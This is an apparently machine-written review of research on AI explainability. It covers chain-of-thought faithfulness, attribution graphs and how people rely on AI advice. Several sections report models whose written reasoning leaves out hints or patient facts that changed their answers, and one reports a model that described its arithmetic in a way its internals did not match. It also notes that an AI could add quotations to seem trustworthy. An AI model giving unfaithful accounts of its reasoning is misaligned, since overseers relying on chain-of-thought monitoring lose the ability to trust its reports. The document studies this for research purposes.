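Betley and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because they developed most of the tasks by testing Claude models first. Many of the biases were small, and the researchers had to compare many replies to different versions of a question to find them. For most commercial models, they could read only a summary of the reasoning.

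### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test treats an incomplete account as a false one. No readable text could record everything a model computes, so any account has to leave things out. They tested whether reasoning that doesn't mention a hint still passes on its effect. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

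effect through the reasoning = p(plain question, hinted reasoning) − p(plain question, plain reasoning)

"Hinted reasoning" is what the model wrote when it saw the hint, and the researchers pair it with the question after removing the hint. With the professor hint, this effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. So the reasoning helped produce the answer and wasn't just a justification added afterward.

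This defends chains of thought against one criticism but doesn't help the loan officer much. The colleague's note could lead the chatbot to write a one-sided argument about debt, and that argument could then cause the refusal. The argument would have affected the decision, but the loan officer still wouldn't learn about the note.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 responses that switched to the professor's answer mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take this to suggest that a single explanation is often incomplete. But 16 independent responses would have an 89% chance of including a mention even if each had a 13% chance, and most users read just one response. In the small models, extra responses made little difference when the hint was in metadata.

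The best evidence that chains of thought reflect how a model reached its answer comes from problems it can't solve without them. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR gave three models maths questions that they had failed all ten times they tried, this time with a clue to each answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to work out. METR examined 21,272 responses in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, and found only three where the reasoning might have left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue.

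METR used a looser standard than Anthropic. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model passes if its chain of thought works through the sum to 23, even if the model claims the numbers came from a dream. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of acknowledging the clue, even when the clues were hard. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, and notes that this may have made them mention the clues more often.

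Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found that a hard task doesn't guarantee a full account. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, sort patients into ten thyroid conditions. They looked at cases where it had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning. They then removed one fact about the patient at a time and calculated

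R = (p_with − p_without) / p_with

where the two p's are the chances of a right diagnosis with and without the fact. If they are 50% and 40%, R is 0.2, so the fact influenced at least a fifth of the right diagnoses. On average, R was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The reasoning almost never used either as a reason.

The patient's sex probably affects the model differently from METR's clues. A model has to work out a hard clue, and that work shows up in the text, whereas a patient's sex can slightly alter many steps without needing one of its own. When Bürger and colleagues added the sex only at the point where the model had settled on an answer, the effect was about 7% of its full size, so most of the influence must have come earlier, while the model was writing the reasoning. They tested only models with up to 31 billion parameters, so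 the largest models might behave differently.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) used one probe to detect whether a model's activations marked a maths problem as solvable, and another to predict whether the model would say it was solvable. Prompts suggesting that a problem had no solution mainly changed the second probe's results. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it to reach its answer. A probe also detects only what researchers trained it to detect.

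A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a question chosen in advance. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a long list of features, with only a few active at once:

activations = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + error

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations for one feature, and each a, usually 0, is how strongly that feature is active. Researchers name a feature by reading text that activates it. An autoencoder is a post-hoc method, unlike Steerling-8B's concepts, which are built into the model.

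An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce an output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a version that works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers train a transcoder. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, an autoencoder rebuilds activations, while a transcoder imitates what part of the model does with them.
2. They substitute the transcoder for those parts and run one prompt. They copy the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, from the original run.
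3. They add "error nodes" for everything the transcoder gets wrong, so that the output matches the original exactly.
4. They calculate how much each word, feature and error node contributes to the others and to the output, remove the weak links and group similar features by hand.
5. They suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

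Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph showed two paths working in parallel. One added "something near 36" to "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a final digit of 5, and the two results combined to give 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That method is correct, but it doesn't match the graph. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, and separately learned its own way of doing arithmetic. The model gave this explanation after answering, so the case doesn't show how often reasoning written before an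 answer is wrong.

### How much the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. According to Anthropic, it took a few hours of human work to understand a graph, even for prompts of only tens of words. The method also doesn't explain why the model's attention moved information between particular words, because it copies the attention patterns.

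Researchers now measure how much of a graph consists of features they can inspect. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports two such scores for several kinds of transcoder. The completeness score, which is the average share of a node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, was 0.89 to 0.90. The replacement score, which concerns the influence that reaches the output through features, was only 0.58 to 0.62. Small gaps compound along a path. If each of five steps were 90% complete, only 59% of the influence would travel the whole path without passing through an error node.

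Circuits built with sparse autoencoders include error nodes, which stand for the part of the model's activity that the autoencoders miss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that removing these nodes severely disrupts the model. The missing part is therefore more than noise, and the part of the circuit that people can read depends on it.

Work in 2026 has mostly extended these methods to new kinds of models and text. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) graphs only what reasoning training adds to a model, and uses this to study why the model writes "Wait" mid-problem. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected words to build a small graph for each sentence of reasoning, then uses the graphs to look for unfaithful sentences. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies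 graphs to a model that also processes images, but human experts still have to work out the final circuit.

### What a user can learn about one answer

If the chatbot's reasons don't mention the note, what the loan officer can conclude from that depends partly on whether she reads its thinking text or its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. In 55% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking text but not in the answer. In 12%, it acknowledged the hint in neither.

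Suppose notes from colleagues sway 20% of the chatbot's recommendations, and that it mentions a note only when the note mattered. At those rates, if the answer doesn't mention the note, there is a 14% chance that the note swayed it. If the thinking text doesn't mention it either, the chance falls to about 3%. But if the chatbot handles notes the way Qwen3-8B handled a patient's sex, the chance stays close to 20% whatever she reads, and she has no way of knowing which case she is in.

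She could delete the note and ask again, but one changed answer could be due to chance. If the note raised the rate of refusals from 60% to 80%, she would need about 80 replies with it and 80 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, as Bürger and colleagues point out about their own experiments, she would learn how often the note matters but not whether it mattered this time. An attribution graph examines a single output, but it requires access to the model's internals and hours of an expert's time.

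Stated reasons are more useful to her as claims about the application, which she can check against the file.

Part of the dispute is about what "faithful" means. Barez and colleagues expect a chain of thought to include every important cause of the answer, though not every computation. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. The two groups disagree mainly about whether leaving out a hint that changed the answer makes an account unfaithful or only incomplete, but the officer needs to know about the note in either case.

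The factual part of the dispute needs experiments in which researchers know what caused each answer. They could train a model to depend on a particular fact in some cases and not in others, much as Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to depend on snow. One group of people would then read the model's reasoning, another would study attribution graphs, and a third would rerun the question with facts removed. None of them should know which fact to look for, since an ordinary user usually won't. Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, had a clear guess in advance when they examined misleading chains of thought.

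## What can an explanation or a confidence score add to a decision?

An explanation can be completely faithful to the model and still make no difference to a decision. If a loan officer would refuse an applicant with or without the explanation, its accuracy helps neither the applicant nor the lender. Decision theory offers a way to work out how much an explanation could improve a decision before anyone runs an experiment. But we first have to define what it means to use a prediction well, which is hard to measure.

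### Measuring appropriate reliance

How much people say they trust a system is a poor guide to what they do with its advice. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who trusted the AI more also followed it more, but trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Within each of the experiment's three groups, the correlation between trust and following the AI was negative, which is hard to explain.

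People also can't report how well they rely on a system if they can't tell when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot. When nobody told them the correct answers, a chatbot with a record of arguing for wrong answers persuaded them 48% of the time, and one with a record of arguing for right answers 38% of the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the first chatbot persuaded them 21% of the time and the second 67%.

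Researchers therefore look at behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that did so. In 20 of them, people answered a question alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. If a question has two possible answers, reliance shows only when the two disagree:

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
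| wrong | right | right | relied on the AI correctly |
| wrong | right | wrong | underrelied |
| right | wrong | right | relied on themselves correctly |
| right | wrong | wrong | overrelied |

Two rates summarise the table:

relative AI reliance = switches to a right AI answer / cases where only the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where only the person was right

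Ten of the 22 studies use these rates. Another ten use an older measure, which counts every final agreement with wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had already chosen the same wrong answer. Some studies also report how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer, regardless of who was right.

Both rates are necessary because an aid can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples took up right advice more often than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but they kept their own right answers less often than people who saw no explanation. A single combined score can hide this, because it goes up when people just follow the AI more, as long as the AI is right more often than not. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score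 by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, yet people were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

### One hundred loan decisions

Suppose the officer and a model each judge 100 past applications, and each answers either "repay" or "default".

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 55 | 15 |
| Officer wrong | 25 | 5 |

The officer is right in 70 cases and the model in 80. They are both right in 55 and disagree in 40. After seeing the model's answers, she follows it in 20 of the 25 cases where only it was right, and in 12 of the 15 where only she was right. She ends up with 55 + 20 + 3 = 78 right answers.

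This is augmentation, meaning that a person does better with AI than alone. It isn't synergy, because the model alone would have got 80. Perfect reliance would give 55 + 25 + 15 = 95.

It is hard to say whether she relied on the model too much or too little. She wrongly followed it 12 times and wrongly ignored it only five times, so her main problem seems to be overreliance. But she would have got 80 if she had followed it every time, so she also seems to rely on it too little. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that published studies contain the same contradiction.

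They resolve it by separating how often she follows the model from how well she chooses when to follow it. Her reliance level is the share of disagreements in which she follows the model, here 32 out of 40, or 80%. She follows it equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, so she isn't telling the two apart and would do as well by following it at random 80% of the time.

Whether 80% is too high depends on what she could have known. Suppose ten of the 40 disagreements involve applicants who have just changed jobs, and she is right in eight of those. The model is right in 23 of the other 30. Her best strategy is to keep her own answer for the ten and follow the model for the rest, which gives 55 + 8 + 23 = 86 right answers at a reliance level of 75%.

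Guo and colleagues then ask how well a perfect reasoner would do if it followed the model 80% of the time, as she does. It would have to follow the model in two of the job-change cases as well, and would average 84.8 correct answers. Of the eight answers she loses compared with the best strategy, 1.2 come from relying on the model slightly too much and 6.8 from relying on it in the wrong cases. If nothing on file distinguished the cases, her best strategy would be to follow the model every time, and 80% would be too low.

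### Why an ideal decision maker needs no explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves a decision. They start with the decision problem. It consists of the possible actions (lend or refuse), the possible states of the world (the applicant will repay or default), the probability of each state, and what each action is worth in each state. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender £1,000, a default costs £3,000 and a refusal earns nothing. If p is the chance of repayment, lending pays on average when

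1000p − 3000(1 − p) > 0

which means when p is above 0.75. This would explain the lender's threshold in the earlier examples.

They then imagine an ideal Bayesian agent. It knows how often every combination of facts, predictions and outcomes occurs, updates its beliefs correctly, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. With information V, it earns on average

R(V) = E[ max over a of E[ u(a, s) | V ] ]

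where u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in state s. Nobody can do better with the same information. Suppose half of all applicants have features that imply a 0.90 chance of repaying, and the other half 0.10. Without seeing any features, the agent would refuse everyone and earn nothing. If it sees the features, it lends to the first half and earns £600 on each loan, or £300 per applicant.

Now add an explanation z, which a program such as SHAP calculates from the features x and the prediction ŷ. Anyone who has x and ŷ could in principle run the same program, so z carries no further news about the state:

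p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

The agent's beliefs, best action and payoff all stay the same, so R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ) and the explanation has no value to the ideal agent.

In the loan example, the SHAP values of 0.075 for income and 0.125 for debt ratio wouldn't change the ideal agent's estimate of whether this applicant will repay. The confidence score of 0.70 wouldn't change it either, because the model calculated that score from the income and debt ratio. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer confidence scores to explanations. It assumes that the decision maker has all the model's inputs. An officer who received only the 0.70 could learn from an explanation, for example, that the debt ratio is low.

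Since explanations can help only people who fall short of this ideal, Guo, Ustun and Hullman measure the shortfall with three values:

- The theoretic value is R(X) − R(∅), the most anyone could gain from using the features instead of treating all cases alike. In the example, this is £300 per applicant, whatever the explanation.
- The human-complementary value is R(X) − R(A), where A stands for the decisions people make without the explanation. If the ideal agent could earn £200 from knowing only the officers' decisions, there is £100 left to gain.
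- The behavioural value is how much people's actual payoff changes when they get the explanation. If the officers' earnings rise from £200 to £230, this is £30.

The first two can show that an experiment isn't worth running, but only an experiment can measure the third.

### Chest X-rays and two old experiments

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied their method to hospital chest X-rays. The decision was whether to do an invasive test for a heart problem, and blood results determined which patients had the problem. Testing a patient with the problem scored 1, testing one without it scored 0, and not testing scored 0.5. Every X-ray is different, so an agent that memorised them would look perfect. To avoid this, the researchers grouped similar cases and checked the results on cases they had held back.

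The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the agent could score without looking at individual patients, so explanations could be useful here. The most similar patient with the same prediction and the most similar patient with a different one were each more informative on their own than LIME or SHAP, but all four explanations contained much less information than the features.

The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the human decisions captured almost none of the available gain. However, the researchers inferred these decisions by applying a rule to radiologists' written reports, rather than using decisions doctors had made about this test. They also didn't show the explanations to any doctors, so the behavioural value is unknown.

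They did calculate behavioural values for two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlights carry no information about a review, so that gain must have had another cause, perhaps that people followed the model more often. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by at most 2 points. The calculation showed that this was because the explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect.

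### What an explanation must do for a real person

An explanation might help the officer where she falls short of the ideal agent. She may see the income and debt ratio but misjudge what they imply together, and an attribution could make the pattern easier to use. Or she may understand the case but choose badly because she has forty files to get through. An explanation could then help her judge quickly whether the prediction is likely to be right, for instance by showing that the model gave great weight to something she knows is irrelevant. Guo, Ustun and Hullman add that a person who has no idea how the facts or predictions relate to outcomes can't use such clues and needs to be told directly how likely the prediction is to be right.

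An explanation, then, can improve her decision only if it gives her something she hasn't already used, in a form she can use. This could simply be a reminder that the model has no information about the new job.

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with 421 people who guessed house prices. They disguised two of the six facts about each house so that a model could use them but people couldn't. After a first guess, people saw the model's prediction and guessed again. Their average error fell by 6.0 percentage points with no explanation and by 5.9 with SHAP values. It fell by 6.9 when the screen also highlighted the features that gave the model information missing from people's own guesses.

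Ordinary attributions thus added nothing, but highlighting unused information helped a little. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the task to include the gap in knowledge. Finding such gaps in practice would require records of how people decide without the model.

The same researchers reanalysed a study in which more than 5,000 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people had seen the predictions, their judgements still contained only about 30%, so they failed to use much of the information in the predictions.

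### Does an explanation have to be verifiable?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it helps someone verify the prediction. They argue that this would be true only if an explanation had to reveal the answer directly. Information can also help indirectly, through what it implies about the prediction and the facts of the case.

The reply is right in theory. In the 100 loan decisions, a note that the model often fails for people who have just changed jobs could raise the officer's score from 78 to 86, even though the note would be the same for every applicant and wouldn't let the officer verify any prediction. The highlights in the house price experiment didn't let anyone verify a price either.

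But Fok and Weld use "useful" to mean that an explanation leads to synergy. The house price experiment measured augmentation, which is improvement over people's first guesses, so it doesn't contradict their table, where only explanations that allowed verification clearly led to synergy. Verification may be the easiest way for a real person to find the model's mistakes, even though it isn't necessary in principle. To use an indirect clue instead, she has to know how much to adjust, as the ideal agent always does.

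### Probabilities and prediction sets

The officer can compare a calibrated probability with the lender's threshold. If the costs change, she can use the same probability with a new threshold. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that prediction sets don't offer this, because a set doesn't show which of its members are more likely.

In the earlier loan example, with a guarantee of 80%, the applicant with a predicted 0.70 chance of repaying got a set containing only "repay". An officer who took that as a recommendation would lend, but if the 0.70 is calibrated, the lender loses £200 on average on such a loan. The set can mislead the officer in this way because the choice of 80% didn't take the lender's costs into account.

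Larger sets raise another problem. Suppose a doctor considers three diagnoses, A, B and C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. She then sees the set {B, C} from a method with 95% coverage. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways of using it, including these:

| How the doctor reads the set | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sure of the set, with her earlier odds between B and C | 5% | 63% | 32% |
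| Everything in the set equally likely, the rest impossible | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The two readings could lead to different treatments, and the guarantee supports neither, because it holds only on average. An ideal agent would know how often each diagnosis is correct when this set appears, but a doctor rarely does.

Prediction sets suit someone who mainly wants to avoid disasters. If she knows only the set, she can best limit her worst-case loss by choosing the action whose worst result within the set is least bad. Some clinicians have described doing something similar, such as checking whether the set includes a condition that would make a drug dangerous. A set can also save effort when there are a thousand possible labels. These benefits depend on the task, and a higher coverage rate doesn't necessarily increase them.

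Calibrated probabilities are limited too, because they reflect only the information the model uses. The 0.70 is correct on average for people with this income and debt ratio, but the officer also knows about the job change, which lowered the probability to 0.54 in the earlier weight-of-evidence example. Hullman and colleagues note that following a calibrated probability as it stands is safe only for someone who has no other relevant information. In that situation, they would expect full automation to give the best decisions, so the case for having an officer would have to rest on something else, such as legal liability.

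### When two judges can beat the better one

If the officer's and the model's answers each come with a confidence level, a program could combine them without any explanation. If the program ignored confidence and tossed a fair coin in each of the 40 disagreements, it would get 75 right on average, halfway between the officer's 70 and the model's 80. To beat the model, the confidence levels must help it pick the right side in more than 25 of the 40.

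The chance of doing so depends on whether the officer and the model make the same mistakes. In the example, both are wrong in only five cases, and their errors are almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Suppose instead that the officer was wrong in all 20 cases the model got wrong and in ten others. She would still be right 70 times and the model 80, but the correlation would be 0.76. She would never be right when the model was wrong, so no way of choosing between their answers could beat the model.

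*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), from a separate group, turns this into a general bound. Under their model of confidence, combining two judges can beat the better one only if the correlation between their errors is below a threshold. Above it, both judges are unsure in most of their disagreements, so their confidence doesn't help to choose between them. In data from people and AI models labelling pictures, pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, and pairs above it gained almost nothing.

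The principle is more dependable than the paper's formula for the threshold, which is exact only when both judges are close to guessing. For two judges who are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives a threshold correlation of 3.2, but no correlation can exceed 1. The paper's plain-language summary gives 0.8 for the same case. A lender therefore shouldn't use the formula to decide whether to combine its officers with a model. The bound also doesn't apply when the judges discuss the case, since the officer might mention the new job and both might reach a better answer.

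### What synergy is evidence of

Many researchers treat synergy as the standard that a person and an AI should meet. Ferrario and colleagues object that it has no clear theoretical basis and that nobody can measure it until the true outcomes are known. It also compares only accuracy, so the pair can achieve it while making unfair errors, and it doesn't account for the size of the gain or the resources it took. If the officer raised her score from 78 to 81 by spending an extra hour on every file, she would achieve synergy, but the lender might reasonably prefer 80 right answers for almost no effort.

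Ferrario and colleagues propose treating past synergy as evidence that a particular way of combining a person with an AI is reliable. The evidence is mainly for third parties, such as a refused applicant or a regulator, who must decide whether to accept the result. Synergy isn't necessary for reliability, since following a perfect model would be reliable even though nobody could improve on it. It isn't sufficient either, because two bad judges can do better together than apart and still be bad. Ferrario and colleagues give synergy most weight when the gain is large enough to matter, lasts through changes in the cases and the software, and doesn't overburden the people involved.

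Treating synergy as only one piece of evidence seems sensible, because an applicant has more reason to care whether the lender's decisions are right than whether the officer beat the software. But synergy is still hard to establish. The lender would have to record the officer's first answer, the model's answer, the final decision and the outcome, and the outcome is usually missing for refused loans.

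## Do explanations lead people to rely on the right predictions?

To test whether explanations improve reliance, researchers usually have people answer a question, see an AI's answer, and then answer again if they wish. Everyone sees the same AI answers, but a randomly chosen group also sees explanations. The other group needs to see the AI's answers because these can help people a lot by themselves. If that group had no AI, researchers would mistake this help for an effect of the explanations.

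### Seeing how the model works

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some people saw the model's formula and weights, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the model was presented.

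In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, seeing the model's formula didn't help people rely on the right predictions. The group that saw a two-feature formula was the best at guessing what the model would predict, but it didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, even though doing so would have improved its estimates. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see a formula corrected these mistakes less than people who had a black-box model.

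The second experiment used lower prices, typical of the whole country, and had much the same results. In the third, people made an estimate before they saw the model, which allowed the researchers to calculate

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's prediction − first estimate)

Someone who changes their estimate from $800,000 to $900,000 after the model predicts $1,000,000 gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. The weights were about the same for the two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box. But people who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. The researchers suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted people from the unusual apartments, and that making an estimate first had given them a chance to notice these apartments. In the fourth experiment, they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments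 for some participants, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

A person may know what a model will predict and still fail to notice a case it can't handle. This is a reason not to show every user the model's formula, but a weaker reason to avoid readable models, since developers can still read them to find errors before anyone relies on them.

### More agreement, whether or not the AI is right

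Many studies had meanwhile reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in nearly all of them the AI would have done better still without the people. Three of the studies had these accuracies:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
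| Predicting someone's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrition in meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |

When the AI is much better than the person, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their accuracy. In the earlier example of 100 loans, the officer got 78 right by following the model in 80% of their 40 disagreements, regardless of whether it was right. If an explanation persuaded her to follow it in 90% of them, still regardless of whether it was right, her average would rise to 79. If she and the model had been equally accurate, each would have been right in 20 of the 40 disagreements, and following it more often would not have changed her average.

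Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They had 1,626 people judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answer reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The explanations were highlights of influential words for the reviews and written arguments for the LSAT questions. The comparison groups saw the AI's answer and its confidence.

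People and the AI together did better than either alone on every task, but explanations didn't significantly increase the gain. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. In a pilot study with beer reviews, the drop in accuracy was smaller when the screen also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. The next design highlighted words for both answers only when the AI was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

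### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

People may accept an AI's wrong answers because checking them isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues that people weigh effort against benefit when they decide whether to accept the AI's answer, work out their own or verify the AI's, perhaps using an explanation. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took as much effort as doing the task, so there was no reason to expect explanations to reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos found that they do reduce it when they make the AI's answer easy enough to check.

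Suppose a participant earns 10p for each right answer and the AI is wrong a fifth of the time. If a check always reveals the right answer, it is worth 2p on average. A participant who values a minute of effort at 5p will skip a one-minute check. If an explanation cuts the check to 20 seconds, the effort costs less than 2p and the participant will do it. On easy questions, which people can check quickly anyway, an explanation should make little difference.

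This account fits Fok and Weld's finding that explanations led to synergy only when people could use them to verify the answer. On this account, overreliance also depends partly on pay and time. The officer with forty files to review might check more carefully if she had twenty, whatever the explanation looked like.

### More confidence, and sometimes more accuracy

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's explanation from the effect of its answer. The study gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. Each person answered alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either written text or a heatmap of the picture.

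| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised only people's accuracy, and the explanation raised only their confidence. A second experiment on these puzzles split 100 people into five groups. The group without AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them.

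The same researchers then found nearly the opposite with LSAT questions. They chose ten questions, six of which ChatGPT-5 had answered correctly, and gave them to groups of 20 people. One group saw only ChatGPT-5's answers, another also saw its explanations, and a third saw the expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
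|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations improved both kinds of reliance, which persuasion alone can't do. Perhaps readers could find mistakes in its argument by checking it against the passage. By contrast, people got only a quarter of the visual puzzles right by themselves, so they probably had little chance of spotting a bad argument about one. The LSAT groups were small, though, and the paper gives the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for corrected mistakes, so at least one is probably an error. People with ChatGPT-5's explanations beat its 60% accuracy, but the experiment had no group that worked without AI, so we don't know whether they would have beaten people working alone.

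### Explanations when the evidence is at hand

*Show me the evidence* tested written explanations when people could already check the answer. Its 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict and two documents they could open. The AI was right about four of the claims. For each claim, people chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the certainty figure.

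| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The gap between the first two rows is 37 points in the first two groups and 39 in the third, so people in all three groups were fairly good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Explanations had no significant effect on reliance, but they did save people some reading, apparently without making them more gullible. This experiment can't show whether explanations would have helped people who had no documents. "Do more research" is also a reasonable response to a right verdict with a certainty of 31%, so the first row may exaggerate underreliance.

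An explanation can also point to evidence in the question itself. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI partners. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw answers and explanations from two AIs, and then gave a final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case, an AI backed a team's answer with 95% confidence, but the team dropped that answer because the other AI, which was right, quoted the question in its explanation.

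The teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AIs' answers and 81.7% afterwards, better than the 77.6% they would have got by always picking the better of the two AI answers. But every AI answer came with an explanation, so we don't know how much the explanations contributed. An observer who coded the teams' reasons for revising an answer found that only 4.4% of decisions rested on an explanation and 54.8% on the AIs agreeing.

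The players' choices also depended more on whether an explanation contained quotations than on how well it showed an understanding of the question. That understanding, as judged by a language model, was the best clue to whether the AI was right. Citing evidence was one of the few features that both attracted the players and was associated with right answers. If an AI learned to add quotations to every answer, they could become a much less reliable clue.

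### Telling people about a model's limits

Developers could warn people in advance about what the model does badly, instead of explaining each prediction better. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK, who judged an AI's predictions about photographs of skin. Every prediction came with a score for melanoma, a reliability score and a map of the important pixels. In one of five introductions, people learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot, even though the skin was the same.

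The researchers measured trust calibration, which is how closely a person's trust in a system matches its reliability. Compared with a minimal introduction, the warning had a small and inconsistent effect on people's ratings of individual predictions. It had no effect on scores on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers accounted for how trusting people were beforehand. Examples of good or bad predictions also made little difference, and calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases.

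That last result isn't surprising, because nobody told the participants which predictions were right. In the chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues, people became much better at resisting bad arguments once they learned the correct answers.

Ventura and colleagues also gave different people different sets of cases, and the set explained far more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did. The researchers suggest this is because people noticed how good the predictions were. But the AI's accuracy differed between the sets, so the sets would have affected calibration even if everyone had given the same trust rating. The experiment measured only trust ratings, so a warning might still change what people do with a prediction.

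### Two meta-analyses

Combining many experiments helps when results are this mixed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each effect size compares people working with AI to a baseline, and an experiment with several groups or measures can supply more than one. A second analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), covers only generative AI, which produces text, pictures or code. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the analysis updates itself as new papers appear.

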